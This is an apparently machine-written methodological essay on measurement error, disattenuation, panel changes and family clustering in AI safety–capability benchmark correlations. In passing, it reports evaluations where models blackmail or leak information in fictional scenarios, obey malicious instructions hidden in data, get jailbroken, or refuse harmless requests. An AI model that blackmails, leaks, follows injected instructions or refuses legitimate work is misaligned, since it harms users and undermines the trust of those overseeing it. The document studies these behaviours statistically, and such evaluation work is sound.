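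Even a score built from twelve benchmarks can measure the wrong thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the leading component of benchmark scores mostly reflects model size, which is a problem for a researcher who wants to adjust for capability instead. Exam scores can also be a poor measure of how well a model does agent tasks. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the average of MMLU and GPQA correlates at 0.60 with success on 40 retail tasks that require tools and several turns of conversation. Reliability in the error model is the squared correlation between a measure and its target, so the exam average has a reliability (λ) of only 0.36 as a measure of the ability to do those tasks, although its question-sampling reliability is about 0.96. The 0.36 is too low because the task score is itself noisy, but if the task score had a reliability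 of 0.8, the corrected figure would still be only 0.45.

With λ that low, the last row of the table applies, and a partial correlation of about 0.5 could come entirely from agentic ability that the exams missed, but only if both safety scores depend strongly on that ability. Residual confounding is a poor explanation for the partial correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test in the panel of Wang and colleagues, because the jailbreak score correlates with the exam average at only 0.08. Dividing by √0.36 raises this to 0.13, and two tests linked only through capability cannot correlate more strongly with each other than either does with capability. The 0.08 is a rough estimate from 21 models, but it would have to be badly wrong for residual confounding to explain the 0.72. Success on the retail tasks does not support that explanation either, since its partial correlation with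 AgentHarm safety is −0.23.

### Errors that two scores share

Random error can only weaken a correlation if the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If they are related, the observed correlation has a second part:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(λ₁λ₂) + error correlation × √((1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)).

If two scores have no true relation, but each has a reliability of 0.6 and their errors correlate at 0.5, the scores will correlate at 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.20. With reliabilities of 0.96, the correlation would be 0.02, so correlated errors matter mainly when reliability is low.

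Li and Ni measured such an error correlation between two indicators of how difficult an image is for a neural network to learn. When both indicators came from the same training run, their errors correlated at 0.28. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 added 0.15 to the estimated correlation between the indicators. Li and Ni avoid this inflation by taking each indicator from a different run. The equivalent for a model panel would be to measure capability and safety with different prompts, graders and answer formats.

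Answer format seems to be a large source of shared error in AI benchmarks. Desai and colleagues examined this with benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, because each concept has benchmarks in more than one format. They distinguished multiple-choice questions, free responses that must exactly match a correct answer, and free responses scored by another language model. They correlated the model rankings for every pair of benchmarks, then regressed these correlations on whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a format. They used a partial Mantel test, which suits data where each benchmark appears in many pairs.

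The coefficients were 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept, both statistically significant. Reducing format to a two-way split between judge-scored benchmarks and all others raised its coefficient to 0.526 and lowered the one for concept to −0.058 (p = 0.998). Whether two benchmarks both use a judge therefore predicts how similarly they rank models better than whether both are about refusal. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like judge-scored tests of refusal.

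The sharp change in the concept coefficient suggests that concept and format overlap in this set of benchmarks, so the exact split between them is uncertain. Shared format also partly reflects a real difference in behaviour, since writing a free response to a harmful request is different from choosing an option in a list. Even so, a capability score built from multiple-choice exams shares its format with a multiple-choice safety test and not with a judge-scored one. Some of the difference between safety tests that track capability and those that don't could therefore come from answer format. The same analysis can test this by comparing multiple-choice and free-response versions of one safety test on the same models.

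The effect of shared graders is easier to check. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both use judges from OpenAI, so a bias in those judges could raise the correlation of 0.72 between them. When Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with each agent's refusal rate on the same tasks, as judged by a Google model, the correlation dropped only to 0.67. A different judge on the jailbreak test ranked the models almost identically to the original judge, with a correlation of 0.98.

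### Disattenuation

The oldest correction, which Charles Spearman proposed in 1904, runs the attenuation formula backwards:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(λ₁λ₂).

The formula requires estimates of both reliabilities, and the errors in the two measures must be unrelated. If the errors are shared, the division also enlarges their contribution, so the spurious 0.20 in the earlier example would become 0.20/0.6 = 0.33. The formula is exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for Spearman ones.

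Wang and colleagues put 21 models through fictional scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone or leak information, and scored how often each model avoided doing so. This score correlated with the exam average at −0.44, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. Resampling the models gives an interval from −0.85 to 0.09, which includes zero.

The correction assumes a reliability of 0.96 for the exam average, the lower of the figures for its two exams. The scenario test has two halves, one for blackmail and one for leaking. Models' scores on the two halves correlate at 0.54, which gives the whole test a reliability of 0.70. Dividing the observed correlation of −0.44 by √(0.96 × 0.70) = 0.82 gives a corrected correlation of −0.54.

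But a reliability of 0.70 is right only if we want to measure misbehaviour in general, with blackmail and leaking as two samples of it. If we want to measure behaviour in these two scenarios, the only error is chance variation over each model's 100 decisions. The typical standard error is 4 points and the standard deviation across models is 26, so the reliability is λ = 1 − (4/26)² = 0.98, and the corrected correlation is −0.45. We can't tell from the data which of the two we should measure.

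The interval also needs correcting. If the reliabilities were known exactly, dividing both ends by the same 0.82 would give −1.04 to 0.11, or −1 to 0.11 after truncating at the lowest possible correlation. The corrected interval is wider and still includes zero. Disattenuation cannot make a non-significant correlation significant, because it increases the estimate and its standard error by the same factor.

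The reliabilities are uncertain, though. The correlation of 0.54 between the two halves comes from 22 models and has a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.78. The reliability of the scenario test could therefore be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.88. Even if the −0.44 were exact, the corrected correlation could then range from −0.87 to −0.48.

*Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) gives a method for combining these uncertainties. The method converts the observed correlation and the square roots of the two reliabilities to Fisher's z scale, finds all combinations of true values compatible with the data, and reports the range of corrected correlations those combinations imply. For the scenario test, that range is roughly −1 to 0.23.

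| Reliability of the scenario test | Corrected correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.44 | −0.85 to 0.09 |
| 0.98, treated as known | −0.45 | −0.88 to 0.09 |
| 0.70, treated as known | −0.54 | −1 to 0.11 |
| 0.70, estimated from 22 models | −0.54 | −1 to 0.23 |

The last interval is somewhat too wide because the method is conservative by design. The usual alternative, which treats the reliabilities as known, gives intervals that are too narrow. In Moss's simulations with fewer than 200 observations, these intervals contained the true correlation far less often than they should. The smallest samples had 50 observations, about twice as many as the main panel of Ren and colleagues. With 100 observations, an observed correlation of 0.20, and reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, the corrected estimate is 0.40, and Moss's interval runs from −0.16 to nearly 1.

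Spearman's correction can give impossible correlations when reliabilities are very low. Li and Ni applied it to their two indicators of image difficulty in each of 100 image classes and got correlations above 1 or below −1 in 70 of them. They also prove that the correction has an infinite mean squared error, because an estimated reliability just above zero makes the result enormous, and that estimating the correlation and the reliabilities from separate training runs does not fix this. They suggest correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper end of each reliability's confidence interval, so that any error leaves the correlation undercorrected. If we treat the two scenarios as repeated measurements, this rule would use a reliability of about 0.83 for the scenario test instead of 0.70 and give a correlation of about −0.49.

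In their simulations with reliabilities of 0.2, the rule left the correlation uncorrected in 94% of runs with 20 observations, and was no more accurate than never correcting. With 500 observations, it more than halved the mean squared error. A few dozen AI models are too few to estimate the reliability well when the correction would be large. Where the reliability is 0.96, the correction is safe but barely changes the correlation.

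Disattenuation doesn't correct for mismatch either. Using the 0.36 from the retail tasks as the exam average's reliability would change −0.44 to −0.88. But the formula assumes that the rest of the variance in exam scores is unrelated to safety, as random noise would be. Some of that variance comes from factual knowledge, which may have its own relation to safety.

### Correcting an adjustment

Errors-in-variables regression corrects the slope by dividing it by the reliability, λ. If the true slope and the reliability are both 0.8, the fitted slope is 0.64, and dividing it by the reliability recovers the true slope. Residuals from the corrected line are uncorrelated with true capability. They correlate negatively with the measured score, because a capability score that is too high by chance raises the prediction and lowers the residual. This can look like overcorrection, but a correct adjustment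 should produce it.

However, the corrected residuals are less accurate for individual models. In this example, the ordinary residual typically differs from a model's true residual by 0.36 standard deviations, and the corrected one by 0.40. Subtracting the full slope removes all of the capability but also adds more of the error u. So the corrected line is better for testing whether adjusted safety still depends on capability, and the ordinary line is slightly better for estimating how safe a particular model is for its ability.

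Partial correlations need the same treatment. Write a for the correlation between the two safety tests and b and c for their correlations with the capability score, as before. The corrected version is

partial correlation = (a − bc/λ) / √((1 − b²/λ)(1 − c²/λ)).

When the capability score's reliability, λ, is 0.8, the two tests that share only capability have a = 0.64 and b = c = 0.716. The adjusted correlation is then zero if the correct λ is used, 0.16 if λ is entered as 0.9, and −0.34 if it is entered as 0.7. A modest error in the assumed reliability is therefore enough to make the adjusted correlation positive or negative when it should be zero.

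A capability score built from many benchmarks can be used to estimate λ. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) splits the indicators of a trait into two sets, estimates the trait from each, and uses the correlation between the two estimates to correct the slope. With twelve capability benchmarks, each set would have six. This method treats benchmark-specific variation as error, whereas splitting the questions of one exam does not. It still misses errors shared by all twelve benchmarks, and it gives no usable correction if the two estimates have a zero or negative correlation.

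Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) works by making the data worse in order to see what happens. Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Random Measurement Error using Regression Calibration and Simulation-Extrapolation*, describe the steps:

1. Estimate the error variance of the noisy score.
2. Add extra random error to the score, with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times that variance.
3. Refit the regression each time, repeat this 100 times for each amount, and average the slopes.
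4. Plot the average slopes against the amount of error, fit a curve and extend it back to the point where no error is left.

With a true slope of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.8, the estimated slope is 0.64 before SIMEX adds noise, and it falls to about 0.58, 0.53, 0.49 and 0.46 as more noise is added. A quadratic curve fitted to these five points and extended to zero error gives 0.78, close to the true value. With a reliability of 0.6, the estimated slope starts at 0.48 and the curve reaches only 0.68, because the true relation between slope and noise bends more steeply than a quadratic. SIMEX is useful because it works for any statistic an analyst can recompute, including a rank-based partial correlation, which has no simple correction formula.

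Nab and Groenwold compared SIMEX with regression calibration, a form of errors-in-variables correction, for estimating the relation between blood pressure and a marker of kidney function in pregnant women. A single blood pressure reading had a reliability of about 0.6. Regression calibration raised the slope from 1.18 to 2.04, and SIMEX raised it to 1.67. The interval from regression calibration, 0.23 to 3.91, was nearly twice as wide as the uncorrected one. In their simulations, regression calibration was unbiased down to a reliability of 0.33, while SIMEX was biased below 0.8.

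Removing the bias did not always make the estimates more accurate. With 125 observations, the uncorrected slope had a mean squared error of 0.015, compared with 0.026 for calibration and 0.019 for SIMEX. The relation in that simulation was weak (blood pressure and age explained 3% of the variance), so for a strong safety–capability correlation, the correction would improve accuracy at a smaller sample size. Still, 125 observations is more than any panel in this literature has after accounting for related models.

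Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate measurement error and the relation between the true scores together. When the control variable has only one measure, they suggest repeating the analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities and reporting where the conclusion changes. In their example, two agreeableness questionnaires each predicted drug use independently of the other only if both had reliabilities of at least 0.92, but the estimated reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79.

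An analyst could easily repeat this exercise for a panel of models. For a capability score based on two benchmarks, they could try values of λ from about 0.6 to 0.96 and see whether the partial correlation keeps its sign. The ordinary intervals will be too narrow, because an analysis that accounts for noise in the control needs far more data. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that when the control is closely tied to both other variables, detecting a true partial correlation of 0.3 with 80% power requires about 80 observations if the control is perfectly reliable, 180 if its reliability is 0.8, and 1,200 if it is 0.4.

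## What happens when the panel changes

The most direct check on a safety–capability correlation is to recalculate it on a different set of models. Wang and colleagues did this repeatedly as they added models to their study, and they reported the early results alongside the later ones. Several early correlations shrank to nearly zero, while others barely changed.

### From seven models to 41

Wang and colleagues studied whether a developer choosing a model for an agent can rely on the score from a single safety benchmark. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Six came from OpenAI, three each from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen team, two each from DeepSeek and Amazon, and one each from Anthropic, Google and Cohere.

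The study includes four agent-safety benchmarks. In R-Judge, the model reads 571 records of agents at work and judges whether each is unsafe. In the other three, the model acts as the agent. InjecAgent (300 items) and AgentDojo (100 items) test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm gives it 44 harmful tasks. The study also includes the MMLU and GPQA exams, the retail tasks, the blackmail and leaking scenarios ("misalignment safety") and the jailbreak test.

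Not every model completed every benchmark. AgentHarm has usable scores for 19 models and AgentDojo for only five, and 18 models have scores on all of R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. On InjecAgent, the share of valid outputs ranged from 39% to 100% and correlated with capability at 0.55, so excluding models with unusable output tends to remove the weaker ones.

In July 2026 Wang and colleagues expanded the panel in two stages. They first tried eight more models, six of which produced scores on both exams. After seeing those results, they listed 17 further candidates, wrote down a prediction, and set rules that excluded models only for failed runs, not for their scores. The final panel has 41 models from 12 developers, 40 of them with a misalignment score. None of the new models took AgentHarm or the retail tasks, so the expansion adds no data for results that depend on those.

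### Correlations that moved

R-Judge specificity, which appears in three of the rows below, is the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless.

| Pair of scores | Smaller panel | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | 0.02 (18 models) |
| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | 0.85 (9) | 0.16 (20) |
| R-Judge specificity and misalignment safety, adjusted for capability | 0.37 (20) | 0.23 (25) |
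| Capability and misalignment safety | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
| Capability and jailbreak safety | 0.08 (21) | 0.34 (41) |

The correlation of −0.64 suggested a trade-off in which models better at recognising harmless activity were also more willing to do harm. With 18 models, there was no evidence of this trade-off.

The drop from 0.85 to 0.16 is harder to attribute to chance. Bonett and Wright's formula gives an interval of 0.31 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.85 on nine models, which excludes 0.16. The first nine models probably differed systematically from the later ones. Part of the drop may also come from the MMLU scores, because Wang and colleagues replaced developers' published figures with their own measurements.

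The weakening from −0.44 to −0.16 matters most for safety, because the original correlation was evidence that more capable models are more willing to blackmail people and leak information. But the 95% interval for the change, −0.25 to 0.78, includes zero, so the expansion does not prove that the relation changed. The same is true of the rise in the jailbreak correlation, where the interval is −0.14 to 0.69.

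The larger panel includes the original 21 models, which keeps the new estimate close to the old one. Comparing the original models with the 19 new ones avoids this overlap. With capability rescaled on the whole panel, the correlation is −0.45 for the original models and 0.07 for the new ones. A rough test that treats the two groups as independent gives a p-value of about 0.11. The correlation also differs within the new group, at 0.54 for the six models from the first stage and 0.01 for the 13 from the second.

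Before the second stage, Wang and colleagues predicted that the full panel would show a correlation between −0.20 and 0.25, with an interval that excluded −0.44. The estimate fell within that range, but its interval, −0.54 to 0.22, includes −0.44. They also tested whether the new mix of developers explained the change. Random sets of 21 models with the original mix had a median correlation of −0.17, so restoring that mix does not reproduce the original figure. Either newer models behave differently or the first 21 gave an unusually negative estimate by chance, and 40 models are too few to tell which.

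### How often seven unrelated models look related

For a panel of seven, the chance of a misleading correlation can be counted exactly. The formula for Spearman's correlation becomes

ρ = 1 − (sum of d²)/56,

so ρ is at least 0.5 when the squared rank differences add up to 28 or less. Seven models can finish a test in 7! = 5,040 different orders. Using the counts in OEIS's *A175929*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, 672 of these orders meet the condition. By symmetry, another 672 give a correlation of −0.5 or below. The chance that two unrelated rankings reach 0.5 in either direction is therefore 1,344/5,040, or 0.27. It is 0.24 if a correlation of exactly 0.5 doesn't count.

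Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models and correlated R-Judge specificity with AgentHarm safety in each. A quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about what unrelated rankings would produce. A correlation of at least 0.64 in either direction occurs by chance about one time in seven.

Of the 31,824 ways to choose seven models from 18, about 8,000 (25%) would give a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, between two scores that are almost uncorrelated across all 18. The chance of a correlation that large between unrelated scores falls to about 3.5% with 18 independent models and 1% with 26.

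### Finding the models that matter

A deletion test recalculates a result with part of the panel left out. When Wang and colleagues dropped one developer at a time, the correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety, which was 0.02 on the full panel, ranged from −0.22 to 0.39. The published scores show that the lowest value comes from leaving out OpenAI's six models and the highest from leaving out Meta's three. So the large panel refutes the claim of a strong trade-off, but it doesn't show that the two scores are unrelated in general.

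An influence score measures how much a result would change if one observation counted slightly less. For a correlation near zero, a model's influence depends on the product of its distances from the average rank on the two measures. The average rank among 18 models is 9.5. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest AgentHarm safety (rank 18) and the lowest R-Judge specificity (rank 1), so its product is 8.5 × (−8.5), or about −72. The products for all 18 models add up to only 7.5. Dividing that total by 484, roughly the largest total possible, gives the correlation of 0.02.

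Llama-3.1-70B contributes −49 to the total and Claude 3 Haiku contributes −41. Subtracting all three contributions leaves 170, which would give a correlation of 170/484 = 0.35. But removing the three models and re-ranking the other 15 gives 0.71, so three deletions turn a panel with no correlation into one with a strong correlation.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed this approach for datasets too large to try every deletion. Their method has four steps:

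1. Give every observation a weight of 1.
2. Calculate how quickly the result changes as each weight falls. This is the observation's influence score.
3. Sort the scores and remove the observations that push hardest towards the current conclusion, up to a chosen share of the data.
4. Repeat the original analysis on what is left.

The last step is to recompute the result exactly without the selected observations. If the conclusion flips, it depends on that small set. If it doesn't, removing a different set might still flip it, because the influence scores only approximate the effect of removing several observations at once.

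Broderick and colleagues applied the method to a trial of small loans to about 16,500 households in Mexico. The estimated effect of access to loans on business profits was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to 0.40. Removing 15 households changed it to 7.03, with a standard error of 2.55, which is a statistically significant increase in profits.

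They trace such fragility to a low signal-to-noise ratio, where the signal is the change needed to overturn the conclusion. Their formulas imply that, to a first approximation, removing m observations can move an estimate by at most √m standard errors. Removing the Mexican household moved the estimate by 0.84 standard errors, close to the limit of 1 for a single observation. Even very large samples can therefore be fragile. Removing 1% of 16,500 households, or 165, could in principle move the estimate by almost 13 standard errors.

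The approximation is poor in a small panel, because removing three models out of 18 removes a sixth of the data. In the example above, it predicted a shift of 0.33, but the real shift was 0.70. The approximation is also unnecessary in a small panel, because there are only 816 ways to remove three models from 18, and a computer can quickly try them all.

Finding the influential models does not justify removing them. Llama-3.1-8B's high AgentHarm score may reflect incompetence, since the benchmark counts a failed attempt as safe and the model produced valid output on only 116 of InjecAgent's 300 items. A researcher interested in willingness to do harm could reasonably exclude models that cannot use tools, but would have to set that rule before looking at the correlation and apply it to every model. Broderick and colleagues recommend keeping fragile results and treating them as less likely to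 hold in a somewhat different population. Panels of AI models keep changing as developers release new ones, so this fragility is a serious limitation.

A correlation can also pass a deletion test and still not appear in a new panel. Across 19 models, the correlation between InjecAgent robustness and AgentHarm safety is −0.33. It stays between −0.51 and −0.23 whichever developer is left out, so no single developer produces the negative correlation. But the approximate 95% interval is −0.69 to 0.16, so a new panel could easily fail to show it.

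*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to AI leaderboards based on votes between pairs of answers. Removing 0.003% of the votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. Rankings from MT-Bench, which uses expert judges and carefully written prompts, were notably more robust. This kind of instability has little effect on a safety–capability correlation, far less than the choice of which models to rank. Swapping two neighbouring models in a ranking of 26 changes Spearman's correlation by less than 0.02.

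### Choosing a panel to get a low correlation

If deleting three models can create a strong correlation, a researcher could also choose models to eliminate a correlation. The reader who commented on the forum post by adamk and colleagues made this point and also argued that newer models have had more safety work. In the reader's view, the correlation describes how AI has progressed so far and is weak evidence about the benchmark itself. If developers start removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, weapons-knowledge benchmarks will begin to correlate positively with capability, even if the questions stay the same.

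Adding one model can greatly lower a correlation, even when the benchmark stays the same. Among the six invented models A to F, the correlation between safety and capability is 0.77. If we add a seventh model, G, that is the least capable and the safest of all, the squared rank differences add up to 50 and the correlation falls to 1 − 50/56 = 0.11.

One of the post's authors agreed that the correlation depends on the models, and also on the benchmarks behind the capability score, but defended it as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow. The author suggested restricting the method to one "model class", meaning models built with the same mix of training techniques, or even to one family, and thought it made most sense there. An earlier draft of the paper had put more emphasis on model class.

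That would prevent the trick with model G if its extra safety training put it in a different class. It would also help with the reader's point about progress, because models in the same class have had similar safety work. But the panel would be smaller and cover a narrower range of ability, which would make the correlation less precise and the capability score less reliable. Researchers would also have to define the classes, and anyone who can adjust the definition after seeing the results can still choose which models to include.

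### Base models against chat models

Ren and colleagues used one panel of base models and one of chat models, so their data can be used to test whether model class matters. Each of the 26 chat models has a base counterpart of the same size from the same developer, though the versions differ slightly in a few pairs. The base panel has only one other model, Yi 9B. If a correlation differs between the panels, fine-tuning may have changed the relation or the difference may be noise, but the mix of developers and sizes is not the reason.

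A test of the difference between two correlations converts both to Fisher's z and divides the gap by its standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For human-written jailbreaks, the gap is 1.077 − 0.325 = 0.752 and its standard error is 0.317, so the ratio is 2.37 and the p-value is 0.018.

| Benchmark | Base models | Chat models | Approximate p-value for the difference |
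|---|---|---|---|
| Human jailbreaks | −0.792 | −0.314 | 0.02 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 0.308 | −0.373 | 0.02 |
| CrowS-Pairs | −0.316 | 0.285 | 0.04 |
| MT-Bench | 0.642 | 0.787 | 0.36 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.697 | 0.812 | 0.41 |
| WMDP, all topics | −0.906 | −0.886 | 0.77 |
| QuALITY | 0.905 | 0.888 | 0.80 |
| Sycophancy | −0.656 | −0.668 | 0.95 |

The test treats the panels as independent, which probably makes it too cautious, because models that share a base are likely to err in the same direction. But the top three rows were selected for their large differences. Ren and colleagues publish about a hundred such pairs, so a couple of p-values this small would turn up even if fine-tuning changed none of the correlations.

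The jailbreak difference is probably real. All 28 of the HarmBench correlations are more negative for the base models, so the difference does not come from one set of prompts, although it could still come from a peculiarity of the panel. It also has a plausible explanation. Base models have not been trained to refuse, so a more capable one gives a more useful answer to a harmful request. Developers do train chat models to refuse, but the amount of training varies between developers and does not necessarily depend on capability.

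The case for a real change is weaker on BBQ and CrowS-Pairs. The correlation goes from positive to negative on the ambiguous BBQ questions and from negative to positive on CrowS-Pairs. There is no obvious reason why fine-tuning would reverse the correlations for two tests of social bias in opposite directions, and none of the four correlations is significantly different from zero on its own. Noise around weak relations would explain the sign changes well enough, so neither sign is worth quoting without testing it on a new panel.

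Ren and colleagues write that their analysis generally does not change markedly with base models. This is true of the strong correlations in the lower half of the table but misleading for jailbreaks, where a researcher with only the base panel would conclude that capability makes models much easier to misuse. In the forum reply, which was more guarded, the author reported differences between base and chat models on several kinds of benchmark, but smaller and less consistent ones than expected.

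### Results that held

Wang and colleagues have one result that held up under almost everything they tried. Across the 20 models with both scores, capability correlates at 0.60 with success on the retail tasks and at −0.41 with misalignment safety. The difference is −1.00 (95% interval −1.48 to −0.49). More capable models did better on the retail tasks but showed no sign of behaving correspondingly better in the blackmail and leaking scenarios.

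The difference stays between −1.16 and −0.90 when any one model or developer is removed. In random sets of ten models, it was always negative, and its size was at least 0.5 in 97% of the sets. The supposed trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm was not this consistent. The difference remains when the panel changes because it is so large, even though the misalignment correlation by itself is not clearly different from zero.

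However, these checks only reshuffle the same 20 models, and nobody has measured success on the retail tasks for the expanded panel. If the retail correlation stayed at 0.60 while the misalignment correlation weakened to −0.16, the difference would still be −0.76. A larger change in either correlation could bring the difference much closer to zero.

R-Judge also provides a stable correlation with capability. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, correlates with MMLU at 0.71 across 20 models. Leaving out each of the nine developers in turn gives correlations from 0.66 to 0.82. The approximate interval around 0.71 is 0.34 to 0.89, so the correlation is clearly positive, but its strength is uncertain. Specificity is computed from the same answers, and its correlation with MMLU stays between 0.04 and 0.32 under the same deletions.

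The partial correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test leaves out Command-R and Qwen-2.5-7B, which have jailbreak scores but no usable AgentHarm result. Wang and colleagues recomputed the correlation with every combination of safety scores the two models could have received, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. It stayed between 0.46 and 0.78, so no pair of missing scores could have reversed its sign.

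Desai and colleagues split their panel into the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released since. They reduced their main findings to nine statistics and recalculated each one within each group. Eight of the nine findings held in both groups.

| Statistic | All 53 models | Before October 2024 | Since October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more capability benchmarks agree with one another than safety benchmarks do | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
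| How much closer BBQ accuracy is to reasoning tests than to bias tests | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Correlation between refusing harmful requests and not refusing harmless ones | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |
| How much more a shared judge predicts agreement than a shared concept does | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.84 |

The effects keep the same sign in the older and newer models, but their sizes change. The advantage of capability benchmarks and the effect of a shared judge both nearly double between the two groups. The criterion for saying that a result "held" also varies, since some statistics must be significant in each group, while for others the sign alone is enough. For example, benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate slightly more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark, by 0.04 in the older group and 0.06 in the newer one. This result counts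 as having held, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The exception is OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests. In the full panel, it is much closer to other tests of excessive refusal than to any kind of capability test, with a statistic of −0.52. The figures for the two groups are −0.38 and −0.36, and their intervals include zero. Desai and colleagues attribute this to the smaller panels, which is reasonable because the sign is the same in both groups. Part of the change in size may come from the statistic itself. It averages absolute correlations, so noise makes weak correlations look stronger, and it then takes the highest of three values.

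Splitting the models by date is a better test than deleting some of them, because each group's result is computed without the other group's models. But the benchmarks and scoring methods are still the same for both groups, and many developers have models in both.

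## Related models and the number of independent observations

The 26 chat models that Ren and colleagues tested come from only eight developers, and Alibaba alone made eight of them.

| Developer | Models | Range of capability scores (panel average 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen1.5) | 8 | −7.56 to 2.46 |
| Meta (Llama 2 and 3) | 5 | −1.86 to 4.58 |
| Mistral | 3 | 0.72 to 4.85 |
| Technology Innovation Institute (Falcon) | 3 | −3.69 to 2.59 |
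| DeepSeek | 2 | −0.62 to 2.94 |
| 01.AI (Yi) | 2 | −0.67 to 1.73 |
| Google (Gemma) | 2 | −4.07 to −1.15 |
| Databricks | 1 | 3.59 |

Alibaba's eight models are different sizes of one version, so they probably share most of their training data and safety training. If that training happened to leave them easy to jailbreak, all eight would score low on a jailbreak test for the same reason. They are also less capable than the panel as a whole, with an average capability score of −1.80, so the panel would seem to show that more capable models resist jailbreaks better. Eight models from eight developers would give that impression only if each one separately happened to be easy to jailbreak.

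### How much the overlap costs

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of a score's variance that lies between families:

ICC = variance between families / (variance between families + variance within families).

It is also the expected correlation between the scores of two models from the same family, which here means the same developer. A value of 0 means that models in the same family are no more alike than models from different families, and a value of 1 means that models in the same family have identical scores.

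The effect on a safety–capability correlation depends on the ICCs of both scores. Once both scores are standardised, the correlation is the average of capability × safety over the n models. If the two scores are unrelated, these products are independent for models from different families. For two siblings, the products have a covariance of ICC(safety) × ICC(capability). Adding up all the pairs gives

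variance of the correlation ≈ (1/n) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC(safety) × ICC(capability)],

where m is the sum of the squared family sizes divided by n. For the 26 models, m is 120/26, or about 4.6. The average family has only 3.25 members, but half of the models belong to the two largest families, which have eight and five. Dividing n by the part in square brackets gives the effective sample size, the number of independent models that would give the same precision.

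The better-known correction, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, is for a mean and contains only one ICC. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to test prompts written from shared templates. With ten prompts per template and an ICC of 0.1, the correction is 1.9, so the prompts carry about half as much information as the same number of independent prompts. If the safety ICC is 0.6, the 26 chat models are equivalent to about 8 independent models for estimating their average safety score. A correlation loses less information because, when a family shares a safety level, its more capable and less capable members push the correlation in opposite directions.

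A simulation in *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) shows how much the predictor's own ICC matters. It has 40 groups of ten observations, and the errors within a group correlate at 0.77. When the predictor is constant within each group, the variance of the estimated slope is 7.94 times what it would be with independent errors. The ratio falls to 0.23 when the predictor varies only within groups, because comparing observations from the same group cancels out the error they share. Alibaba's eight model sizes cover most of the panel's capability range, so they are much more informative than eight equally capable models from one developer would be.

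The next table applies the correlation formula to the 26 chat models. The ICCs are assumptions, chosen to show a range of plausible cases.

| Assumed safety ICC | Assumed capability ICC | Effective number of models | Approximate correlation needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 20 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 16 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 9 or 10 | 0.65 |

The published capability scores give an ICC of about 0.15, but with eight developers the 95% interval runs from 0 to roughly 0.65. For safety, the closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' expanded panel. They adjusted safety ranks for capability and measured how strongly the remainder depended on the developer, using the 33 models from developers with at least three. The effect size, which is on a similar scale to an ICC, was 0.34 for the blackmail and leaking scenarios and 0.57 for the jailbreak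 test. A safety ICC of 0.6 is therefore plausible for some tests, but 0.8 looks pessimistic.

Even in the pessimistic case, the correlations for MT-Bench (0.787), TruthfulQA (0.812) and weapons knowledge remain significant. The one for sycophancy (−0.668) is barely significant, and the one for AdvGLUE++ (0.458) is not significant even with 16 effective models. If all 113 correlations that Ren and colleagues list were truly zero, about 14 would reach 0.40 in either direction with 16 effective models, and about 30 would with nine or ten. In fact, 54 do, so their main finding still stands, but by a smaller margin than the count of 26 models suggests.

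Larger panels often add more models from developers already included than from new ones. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed 81 models from a public safety leaderboard, including 21 from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. They warn that models from one developer share training pipelines and "are not independent examinees". Even if each of the other 49 models had its own developer, m would be 7.5. With ICCs of 0.6 and 0.3, the 81 models would be equivalent to at most 37 independent ones. Roughly tripling the panel from 26 to 81 models would therefore little more than double the effective number.

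### How alike related models are

Limited evidence suggests that models from the same family behave similarly on safety tests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested several generations of Llama and Qwen models on ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups. Refusal and compliance varied less within each family than between the two, and the study suggests that safety training matters more than model size. With so few generations, however, the differences between families were not significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance).

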